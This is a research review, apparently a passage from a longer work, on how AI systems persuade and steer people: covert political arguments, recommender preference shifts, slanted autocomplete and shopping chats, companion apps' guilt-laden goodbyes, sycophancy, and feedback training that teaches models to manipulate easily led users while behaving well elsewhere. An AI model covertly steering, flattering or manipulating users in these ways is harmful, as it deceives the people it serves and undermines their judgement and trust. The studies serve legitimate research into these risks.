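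How much a version of the AI changed people's opinions had little relation to how many signatures it collected. The correlation between the two effects, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. Telling the model to use facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the techniques raised signing the most, by nearly 24 points.

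These correlations are less conclusive than they sound. With only 15 data points, a measured value of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to just over 0.5. They also compare versions of the AI, not people, so they don't show that someone whose opinion changes will fail to act on it. The finding about facts is firmer because it appeared in both experiments.

In the same data, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. An AI system set up by a congregation might therefore find few minds left to change, but still collect a good deal of money and effort from members. In the contest with the canvassers, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm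 that had spent seven years raising money for that charity raised it by 7 pence. Giving up part of a pound is a small sacrifice, however, and nobody has shown that a chat can persuade people to make a large one.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these people were paid to talk about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested an assistant that people were given for everyday use, which was set up to make political arguments when an opportunity arose.

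The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it, planning trips and looking things up. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Another 1,106 used the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

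The topic was well suited to persuasion because few Americans have firm opinions on basic income, and it comes up naturally in talk about jobs, taxes and automation. Under a deliberately mild instruction, the assistant was to make its case in a sentence or two, at most once in a conversation, and only if the remark fitted.

After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The covert assistant would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile, and the open one would move them to the 64th. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and seven weekly surveys showed no sign that it grew over time.

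Part of the explanation is that basic income rarely came up. The covert group held 92,308 conversations, or about 65 per person, and roughly two of those 65 touched on the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then put an economics story at the top of everyone's daily news digest and added suggested conversation topics about money. Over the remaining three weeks, the share rose to 60%.

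If the instruction had no effect on the people who never encountered the topic, the whole average shift came from the 60% who did:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations per exposed person

Velez and colleagues make a stricter calculation, counting only people who heard the assistant argue the side it had been given. The hidden instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on them is 0.068. Going by the two methods, reaching everybody would have raised the covert effect from 0.034 to between 0.057 and 0.068. One open conversation had an effect of 0.36, five or six times as large.

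More frequent remarks don't seem to help much either. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard over twice as many arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, and they moved no further. The remarks may simply have been too slight. In a typical covert conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, against 212 in the open one. Time probably matters as well, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people whose chats had offered an opening in the day before the survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14. (That group selected itself by what it chose to talk about, so the figure is only suggestive.)

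The same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, had larger effects in a separate test before the launch. They shifted opinion on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in single conversations devoted to it.

A side experiment helps to show whether the covert campaign on basic income had little effect because it was secret or because the assistant had few opportunities to make its case. During the settling-in weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had hidden instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the other half a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the basic income campaign, although it was just as secret. The topics differ, and the researchers had not preregistered this analysis. Still, the result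 suggests that hidden persuasion can work reasonably well once someone has told people what to talk about.

Participants in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade than the comparison group did. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they used it just as much during the study. Velez and colleagues find this fairly reassuring, because a firm that wants a larger effect has to argue more openly, and then its users may leave and regulators will find the evidence in its chatbot's answers. This reassurance depends on users having another assistant to switch to.

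### How long the effects last

Most of the shift fades, at a roughly similar rate across the studies. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Among voters in the election study, about a third remained after more than a month, according to an online summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The social media effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 in three weeks, and by nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero.

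In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from the contest with the debaters five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which might not be a real effect. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, participants received a new £1 to give away, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on how much they gave.

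In the social media experiment, people who had talked with the slanted assistant became less likely to say that scientists agree social media is harmful, and about half of that change remained eight weeks later. By then, their opinions on whether social media does more good than harm had returned to where they started. The lasting change was measured by a single survey item, but changes in what people think experts believe may last longer than changes in their own opinions, perhaps because people rarely have occasion to revise their idea of what experts believe.

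Nobody knows how long either effect on views about basic income lasted. The researchers had planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the initial covert effect was so small.

### When one operator sets the lessons and the news

No experiment has tested persuasion in a community where one operator sets the curriculum and the news and no rival disputes either. We can only infer what would happen there, starting from the conditions that limited the covert assistant.

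The operator of an enclave could have the assistant raise a subject without waiting for people to mention it. Ruth's son spends his morning on a history lesson that the assistant chose, which gives it more than two sentences in which to influence him. The nearest comparison is the social media experiment, in which people discussed an assigned subject with an assistant whose slant they didn't know about. Small changes to the daily digest and suggested topics nearly doubled the number of people who had encountered basic income. A council that wrote the whole digest could reach everyone in a week. If its lessons worked like the experimental conversations, each might shift opinion by 0.17 to 0.36 standard deviations, at least on subjects where people had no firm views.

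The AI could also repeat its lessons. Suppose that a lesson moves opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, that 40% of any shift survives for a month, and that shifts add up. With one lesson a month, opinion would eventually be 0.36 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.60 standard deviations from its starting point just after each lesson, and 0.24 just before the next. The same calculation for weekly lessons gives about 1.8, far more than any of these experiments has produced, which is a good reason to doubt that shifts simply add up. Repeating a fact gives people no new information, and the people who heard the most covert remarks were no more persuaded than the rest. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides records of 770 Italians who each discussed one topic with one model in four weekly sessions. All of them talked to a model, so there is no untreated group to show how their opinions would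 have changed anyway.

The absence of rivals could matter partly because no opponent warns people that the AI may be biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue for economists' consensus view on questions that people often get wrong. It was less persuasive when people thought it politically biased. In the valley, no newspaper will tell Ruth that the assistant is biased, and if she works it out herself, she has no other assistant to switch to.

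An opponent also supplies facts for the other side. After these experiments, participants went back to their friends, headlines and advertisements. Some of the fading may be due to what they heard there, and the rest is presumably due to forgetting. No study has separated the two. An enclave's lessons would last much longer than the experiments suggest if rebuttal causes most of the fading, but they would fade at about the same rate as elsewhere if people mainly forget.

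Other considerations point to weaker effects. Many members of an enclave would already agree with the operator, which leaves less room to change their beliefs. Pupils can sit through a lesson every morning without believing it. In the contest with the debaters, the AI's advantage over humans was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, and members know a great deal about their own lives. Ruth grew up with her sister, so she could check a dense paragraph of claims about her against thirty years of memories. The assistant would probably be more persuasive when telling Ruth's son about the city, which he has never seen.

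## How choosing what people see changes what they want

Ruth's assistant can also influence her without arguing for anything. When it reads her a story about layoffs and skips the one about the trade school, it makes no claim that she could dispute. Similarly, she can choose freely among the three pairs of boots, but whichever she picks, the money goes to a supplier on the council's list.

An AI system can change what people want by ranking what they see and leaving some things out. It can set a default, which is what happens if a person does nothing, such as a grocery order that repeats every week until someone cancels it. It can also suggest wording. If Ruth begins a message to her sister with "I've been thinking", the assistant might suggest "that we should leave things as they are", and she only has to press a key to accept it.

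Years of choosing what people see may change what they like as well as what they do. A system that learns from people's behaviour could come to exploit this even if nobody intended it to.

### A system that gains by changing its users

The programs that pick the next video or post are called recommender systems. Write θ(t) for a person's preferences at step t, and a(t) for the item that the system shows at that step. Seeing the item may alter the preferences a little, so that

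θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), a(t))

Here f stands for however people happen to change, which nobody knows exactly and which differs from person to person. Suppose the system scores a point each time the person finishes an item, and let p(θ, a) be the chance that someone with preferences θ finishes item a. Over T steps, the system's expected score is

p(θ(1), a(1)) + p(θ(2), a(2)) + … + p(θ(T), a(T))

A short-sighted system picks each item to maximise the current term. A system that maximises the whole sum can also choose early items for their effect on θ, moving the person towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

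For example, take someone who finishes 50% of mild videos and 40% of angry ones. Assume that ten angry videos would give this person a taste for them, so that from then on they finish 90%. (The numbers are invented.) Over 100 videos, the two approaches give:

- mild videos throughout: 100 × 0.5 = 50 completions
- ten angry videos, then 90 more: 10 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.9 = 4 + 81 = 85 completions

The first ten angry videos produce four completions, one fewer than ten mild videos would have produced. The system makes up this loss by the thirteenth video. A short-sighted system would compare 40% with 50% and keep showing mild videos, so it would never detect that the loss is temporary.

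The system can learn to make the person angrier without anyone telling it to. In training, it tries different sequences on many people, and the learning algorithm reinforces whichever sequences led to more completions. Its engineers may see only that completions have gone up.

Steering doesn't always raise the total, though. If the ten angry videos raised later completion to just 50%, the total would be 49, slightly lower than without steering. It would be lower still if angry people got tired of the app and deleted it.

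It is also hard to say whether the person has been harmed. At first they would finish 40 of a hundred angry videos and 50 of a hundred mild ones, so the change looks bad when judged by their original preferences. By the end they would finish 90 of the angry ones, and if asked, they might say that the recommendations had become much better.

### Research on preference shifts

Krueger and colleagues argue in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a system causes in the population it makes predictions about. They call an incentive to cause such a change hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and they warn that a new learning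 algorithm or training routine could lead the system to act on it. An engineer might therefore adopt a better training method for unrelated reasons and end up with a system that influences its users to make them easier to predict.

Two later papers by Carroll and colleagues examined how to detect such steering and how to define what is wrong with it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposed estimating, before launch, how a recommender would change its users' preferences, and penalising it for going beyond a set of shifts considered safe. In simulations, the penalised systems stayed much closer to the safe shifts. But the method needs a model of how people choose, and no one can check its estimates against a person's true preferences, because only behaviour is visible.

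*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extended the usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions so that a person's criteria for judging outcomes can change along the way. It compared eight definitions of what it means for a system to serve such a person. Each either could permit undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. A system that had to judge everything by a person's initial preferences would rightly reject the angry videos, but it would also reject the first year of violin lessons for a child who would later have loved the instrument.

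A more recent theoretical paper, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. It finds conditions under which they are better off despite consuming less. Ruth would find this defence difficult, because ignoring her assistant's recommendations would mean going without news or boots.

Companies have been training their systems to account for longer-term effects, which is what made steering profitable in the example. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, now ranks items partly by their expected effect on later use. Live tests showed gains in engagement and in how many users came back. One of the rewards is for getting users to take up something beyond their established interests.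 The company is therefore explicitly rewarding a change in its users' interests, though someone who came for recipes and stayed for gardening may well be grateful.

A field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) also found part of the feedback loop on a real platform. The platform ran a temporary content moderation campaign meant to do some social good. People behaved differently during the campaign, the recommender learned from their behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended, which nobody had planned. This shows a recommender adapting to people, but the model also requires people to adapt to the recommender.

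### Experiments on social media feeds

The largest early experiments detected no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users saw substantially different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Other experiments in the same collaboration removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. These had no effect on polarization, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

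Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning an algorithm off was the wrong test. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had been using the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

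Turning it on moved people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. People who had it turned on became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Turning it off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes.

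The researchers think this happens because people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Users who turned it on started following conservative activists. The accounts they followed then supplied 60% more conservative posts than the accounts followed by users who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts. In the model, the list of accounts a person follows is a visible part of θ, and the algorithm changed that list.

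Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and may react more strongly to a change. The estimates are also rough, because only about 1,200 participants started on that feed.

Other researchers have left the algorithm on and moved or added particular posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 X users in the summer before the 2024 US election. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperating with the other party. For a week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds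 of some participants and added a few to the feeds of others.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each shift is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. While scrolling, the first group was also about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale and the second about 5 points angrier, but the difference in mood had gone by the final survey.

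Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test with similar tools. For up to six months around the same election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives. Researchers had designed four of the alternatives to reduce hostility between the parties. The fifth inserted articles from a politically mixed set of reliable news outlets and was meant to improve people's knowledge of the news. Averaged over the five, dislike of the other party relative to one's own fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. This effect is tiny, slightly smaller than that of the covert remarks about basic income. The largest fall, 0.044, came from the added news articles, although they had no clear effect on how much people knew about the news.

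### Why the feed experiments disagree

The experiments differed in what they changed and what they measured. A chronological feed removes the algorithm's choices but doesn't target hostile posts, so it may make one person's feed less hostile and another's more so. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they suspected of doing harm. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in how people felt about the parties, but those feelings are more settled than opinions on this month's news.

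Results also depend on how much of a person's media use the researchers controlled. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. They also couldn't change what politicians and journalists posted. Those posts might have become less hostile if hostile posts had stopped reaching everyone. The result of an experiment lasting a few weeks may also depend partly on which weeks the researchers picked. In a simulation, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that switching to a chronological feed would have increased engagement in about a third of the months studied.

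An enclave's operator would face few of these limits. It would control every screen for years and could commission stories as well as rank them, which is a reason to expect larger effects than these, though any figure would be a guess. The results on X also suggest that the effects would continue after the steering stopped. If a new council told the assistant to stop slanting the news, Ruth would presumably keep the favourite programmes and writers she already had.

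These experiments give less support to the idea that a system would start steering people by itself because doing so increases engagement. Showing people more or fewer hostile posts had no measurable effect on how much they used X, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day but raised it on X by about 19. It is therefore not clear that a system that maximised engagement would get more of it by making its users hate one another. Giving them some other taste might increase engagement, but no field experiment has run for long enough and on enough kinds of content to find out.

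### Writing with a slanted assistant

Unlike a feed, suggested wording reaches people while they are deciding what to say. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others saw grey text continuing their sentences whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word. The suggestions came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers gave hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The model tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

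The suggestions roughly doubled how often people argued the model's side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. The suggestions shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. In the eight-week study, a slanted conversation about social media and mental health produced a similar shift of 0.17, but the writing assistant did not converse with anyone.

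Laziness explains some of the effect on the writing, since the paid participants who finished in under 160 seconds followed the model most closely. But those who took four to six minutes also moved towards its side, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking at each moment. A suggestion usually appeared about two seconds into a pause, before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then stopped looking for their own ideas and began judging the one on the screen, building on it if they agreed. They felt in full control throughout because they could always delete the text.

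The same team analysed 1,291 writing sessions and found that when a suggestion raised a topic, the finished essay was much more likely to cover it, even after allowing for text the writer had accepted directly. Some of this link might exist because a model continues whatever a writer has begun, so the writer's topic shapes the suggestion. Still, the finding fits what the 19 writers described.

A larger study followed in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with more than 2,500 participants and more serious subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, or nearly an eighth of the scale's range. That is roughly as much as a model shifts people by arguing openly for ten minutes.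 Even participants who accepted none of the suggestions moved toward the AI's position, apparently just from reading them.

Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on all three studies, now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. Ruth's son couldn't easily do this. If the assistant assigns him an essay on why the founders left the city and also suggests the first sentence, he may never find out what he would have written himself.

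### Shopping with a slanted assistant

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an assistant can steer purchases. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page and others chatted with one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly marked one book in five as sponsored, at random, so on average the sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had steered their choice and, if so, towards which books.

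| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

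(People who noticed no steering count as zero in the last column.)

Putting sponsored books at the top of the search page barely changed how often people chose them from the 20% expected by chance. What the model wrote about the books mattered far more. It attached warnings and reservations to the unsponsored books, or gave them a flat line or two, while its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The more the model criticized or played down the alternatives, the more likely the conversation was to end in a sponsored choice, and this link was stronger than for any kind of praise. The models rarely made things up. They chose these tactics themselves, so the pattern doesn't prove that playing down the alternatives caused the choices, but it would be an obvious method for an operator who wanted to avoid telling lies.

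Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up anywhere else, so the assistant was their only source, as it would be in an enclave but not in ordinary shopping. Unlike people in an enclave, however, participants could still see the books that the model was talking down, whereas Ruth saw only the council's boots. An assistant that leaves out the alternatives doesn't need to persuade anyone, because everyone who buys anything will buy what its operator wants.

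People can choose a book once without acquiring a taste for that kind of book, and a free e-book is a small matter. But participants did seem to stand by their choices. When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between those the model had persuaded and those who had used the search page.

### Whether people notice

People mostly don't notice when they are being steered. Only 22% of shoppers whom a model was openly trying to persuade said they had noticed any steering. In the study of reranked feeds, 74% of participants reported no effect on their experience of X, even though they had installed the reranking software. Chenyan Jia, who helped run the study, told Northeastern University that "basically you can't notice anything", and pointed out that the researchers hadn't removed any posts. In the death penalty study,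 about three-quarters of those who received biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

People notice a slant more easily if it goes against their own opinion. In Jakesch's study, 30% of the writers who disagreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who agreed. Enclave members who already share the council's views would therefore be the least likely to notice the assistant's slant.

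Warning people doesn't seem to help much. The labels and warnings in the book experiment reduced sponsored choices by about 6 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Naaman says his team warned participants about the bias before and after they wrote, and "nothing helped".

A full explanation worked slightly better. After Salvi and colleagues told shoppers what the experiment was about and which books the model had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had turned down the dollar now took it. Ruth could get such an explanation only from someone in the valley who had seen the council's instructions to the assistant.

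## How AI systems affect and steer feelings

When Ruth's assistant lets her talk about her sister for an hour, it may change how she feels without changing her opinions. It could pick cheerful or gloomy things to tell her, become company she needs, or agree with her that the quarrel was her sister's fault. Researchers have measured each of these influences and found effects ranging from almost none to moderate. They have mostly measured side effects of systems designed to be pleasant or to keep people talking. Nobody has tested whether an operator could deliberately steer the feelings of a whole community.

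### Mood and what people see

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from some of its users to test for emotional contagion, the spread of a feeling from one person to another. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which covered 689,003 people. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, another saw fewer negative ones, and comparison groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in people's own posts.

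When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Participants wrote fewer than 200 words each that week on average, so the drop comes to about one positive word for every five people. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects. The largest of these changes was 0.02 standard deviations, which is even smaller than the effect of eight weeks of covert remarks about basic income and detectable only with a very large sample.

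Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects still matter on a site as big as Facebook, where they would add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. They may be right, but the words people post are an imperfect measure of their mood. Someone whose feed has become more cheerful may feel no better, but complain less because they think a complaint would look out of place.

Facebook did not ask any of these people for specific consent. It relied on the data policy they had accepted when they joined. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent.

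In an experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues asked people how they felt and found larger changes, though they didn't last. An assistant that reads someone the news every morning could keep renewing such a mood. It could also choose its tone of voice and when to speak, which a feed can't do, though how much that would add is a guess.

### Growing attached

A friendly assistant offers something closer to a relationship. It jokes, asks after people and talks as if it had feelings, and they confide in it and come back. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied this friendliness to isolate its effect. The researchers identified a direction in the internal activity of Meta's Llama model that corresponded to seeking a relationship, then steered the model along or against it to create five versions,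 from cold and formal to effusive. In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the UK each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed their emotions and personal lives, and others government policy.

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. People still grew more attached. Those with a friendly AI reported 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended. This sadness increased over the month in every group, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily chats. Participants also felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a split between liking and wanting that psychologists have studied in addiction, where people keep seeking something they enjoy less than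 they used to.

The researchers classified 23% of participants as coming to want the AI more while liking it less. Friendliness and emotional conversation together produced about one additional case for every 11 people. If the same held for the valley's four thousand residents, there would be about 360 additional cases. However, the classification is based on how a few ratings changed over four weeks and is not a diagnosis. Another 45% came to both like and want the AI more, which could equally describe the start of an ordinary friendship.

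Attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, and the most effusive version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less friendly than that. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations made little difference, partly because people thought the friendly versions knew them even when those versions had no memory. Ruth's attachment to her assistant may therefore come more from its friendly manner than from its remembering her sister's name.

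Talking to a friendly version improved people's mood slightly more than talking to a cold one, but the benefit shrank over the month, and friendliness had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health by the end. Participants who discussed their emotions finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

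Many companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, make money from subscriptions, extras and advertising, so they gain when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps responded when a user tried to leave. In each of 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye.

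On five of the apps, 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies were complaints that the user was leaving too soon, others hinted at a secret, and a few described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, never used any of these tactics. Its maker presents it as a wellness companion and sells no premium extras, so the difference probably comes from what companies design their apps to do.

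The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Those who got an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average, compared with 42 seconds for those who got "Please don't leave, I need you!" The most effective reply was a promise to say one more thing. People who got that reply stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.2 after the ordinary farewell.

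Guilt explained none of the extra time or messages, although several of these lines seem designed to cause it. Some people kept reading out of curiosity after the promise of one more thing, and others wrote back because they were angry. Many were being polite. In a sample of those who replied, three-quarters said again that they were leaving.

Guilt may work better on someone who has confided in an assistant for years than on someone who has talked to one for fifteen minutes. In a further experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. That would discourage a firm with competitors more than it would discourage Ruth's council.

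### Loneliness

Some people feel less lonely after talking to an AI companion. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that one 15-minute conversation with a warm, helpful chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a helpful chatbot without the warmth had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. People who talked to the warm version every day for a week also felt less lonely.

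PsyPost describes a longer study in which people who followed a programme of conversations and exercises with the companion app Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than a comparison group with access to counselling and mental health events.

Other recent trials have been less encouraging:

- UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.
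- Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. Compared with people who carried on as usual, they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood.
- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, gave 981 people a chatbot for four weeks and varied its voice and the type of conversation. Neither had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

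In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had. This is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because people who are already lonely may use chatbots more. Loneliness and chatbot use may also each increase the other. Hedrih (2026) reports on a year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries, in which lonely people seemed more likely to seek a chatbot's company and may have become lonelier as a result.

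The French trial avoids this problem by assigning people at random. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the people who talked to an AI found the conversations pleasant but ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, which may explain the loneliness. Louis Fréget suggests that a chat may sometimes prolong brooding and leave someone less inclined to go out. But the trial had 12,365 participants, enough to detect even small changes, so the harm to a typical person may be slight.

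These results conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can comfort someone for an evening and still do harm over a month if it takes the place of company. The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. An old man snowed in at the top of the valley may have nobody to eat with anyway, so the assistant could be good for him. Ruth has neighbours, and her hour with the assistant might replace an hour with one of them.

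### Approval

People also like an AI that takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. The models approved of what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

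To test the effects of this approval, the team asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI over eight exchanges. The AI either took their side or disapproved of their actions. People whose AI took their side felt about 1 point more certain on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. Across the experiments, people trusted the flattering AI more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. Many called it objective or fair.

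Giving the advice in a colder tone or labelling it as AI-generated did not weaken its effect on people's judgement of the conflict. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the effect.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone, because the other AI disapproved. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. "Dependence" in their title means only that people said they would come back. Still, Ruth might tell the assistant about the quarrel, hear that she was right and put off phoning her sister for another year.

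### How training on approval can single out vulnerable users

If people reward agreement, a developer who trains a model on their ratings will get more of it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that such training can also teach a model to treat different people differently. The process goes like this:

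1. The model talks with many users, and its replies vary a little by chance.
2. Users give each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and post-training makes the approved replies more likely.
3. Some conversations contain hints about the user, such as signs of being easily led. If harmful encouragement earns approval mainly in those conversations, the model learns to give it there and to behave well elsewhere.
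4. The developer releases the adjusted model and repeats the process.

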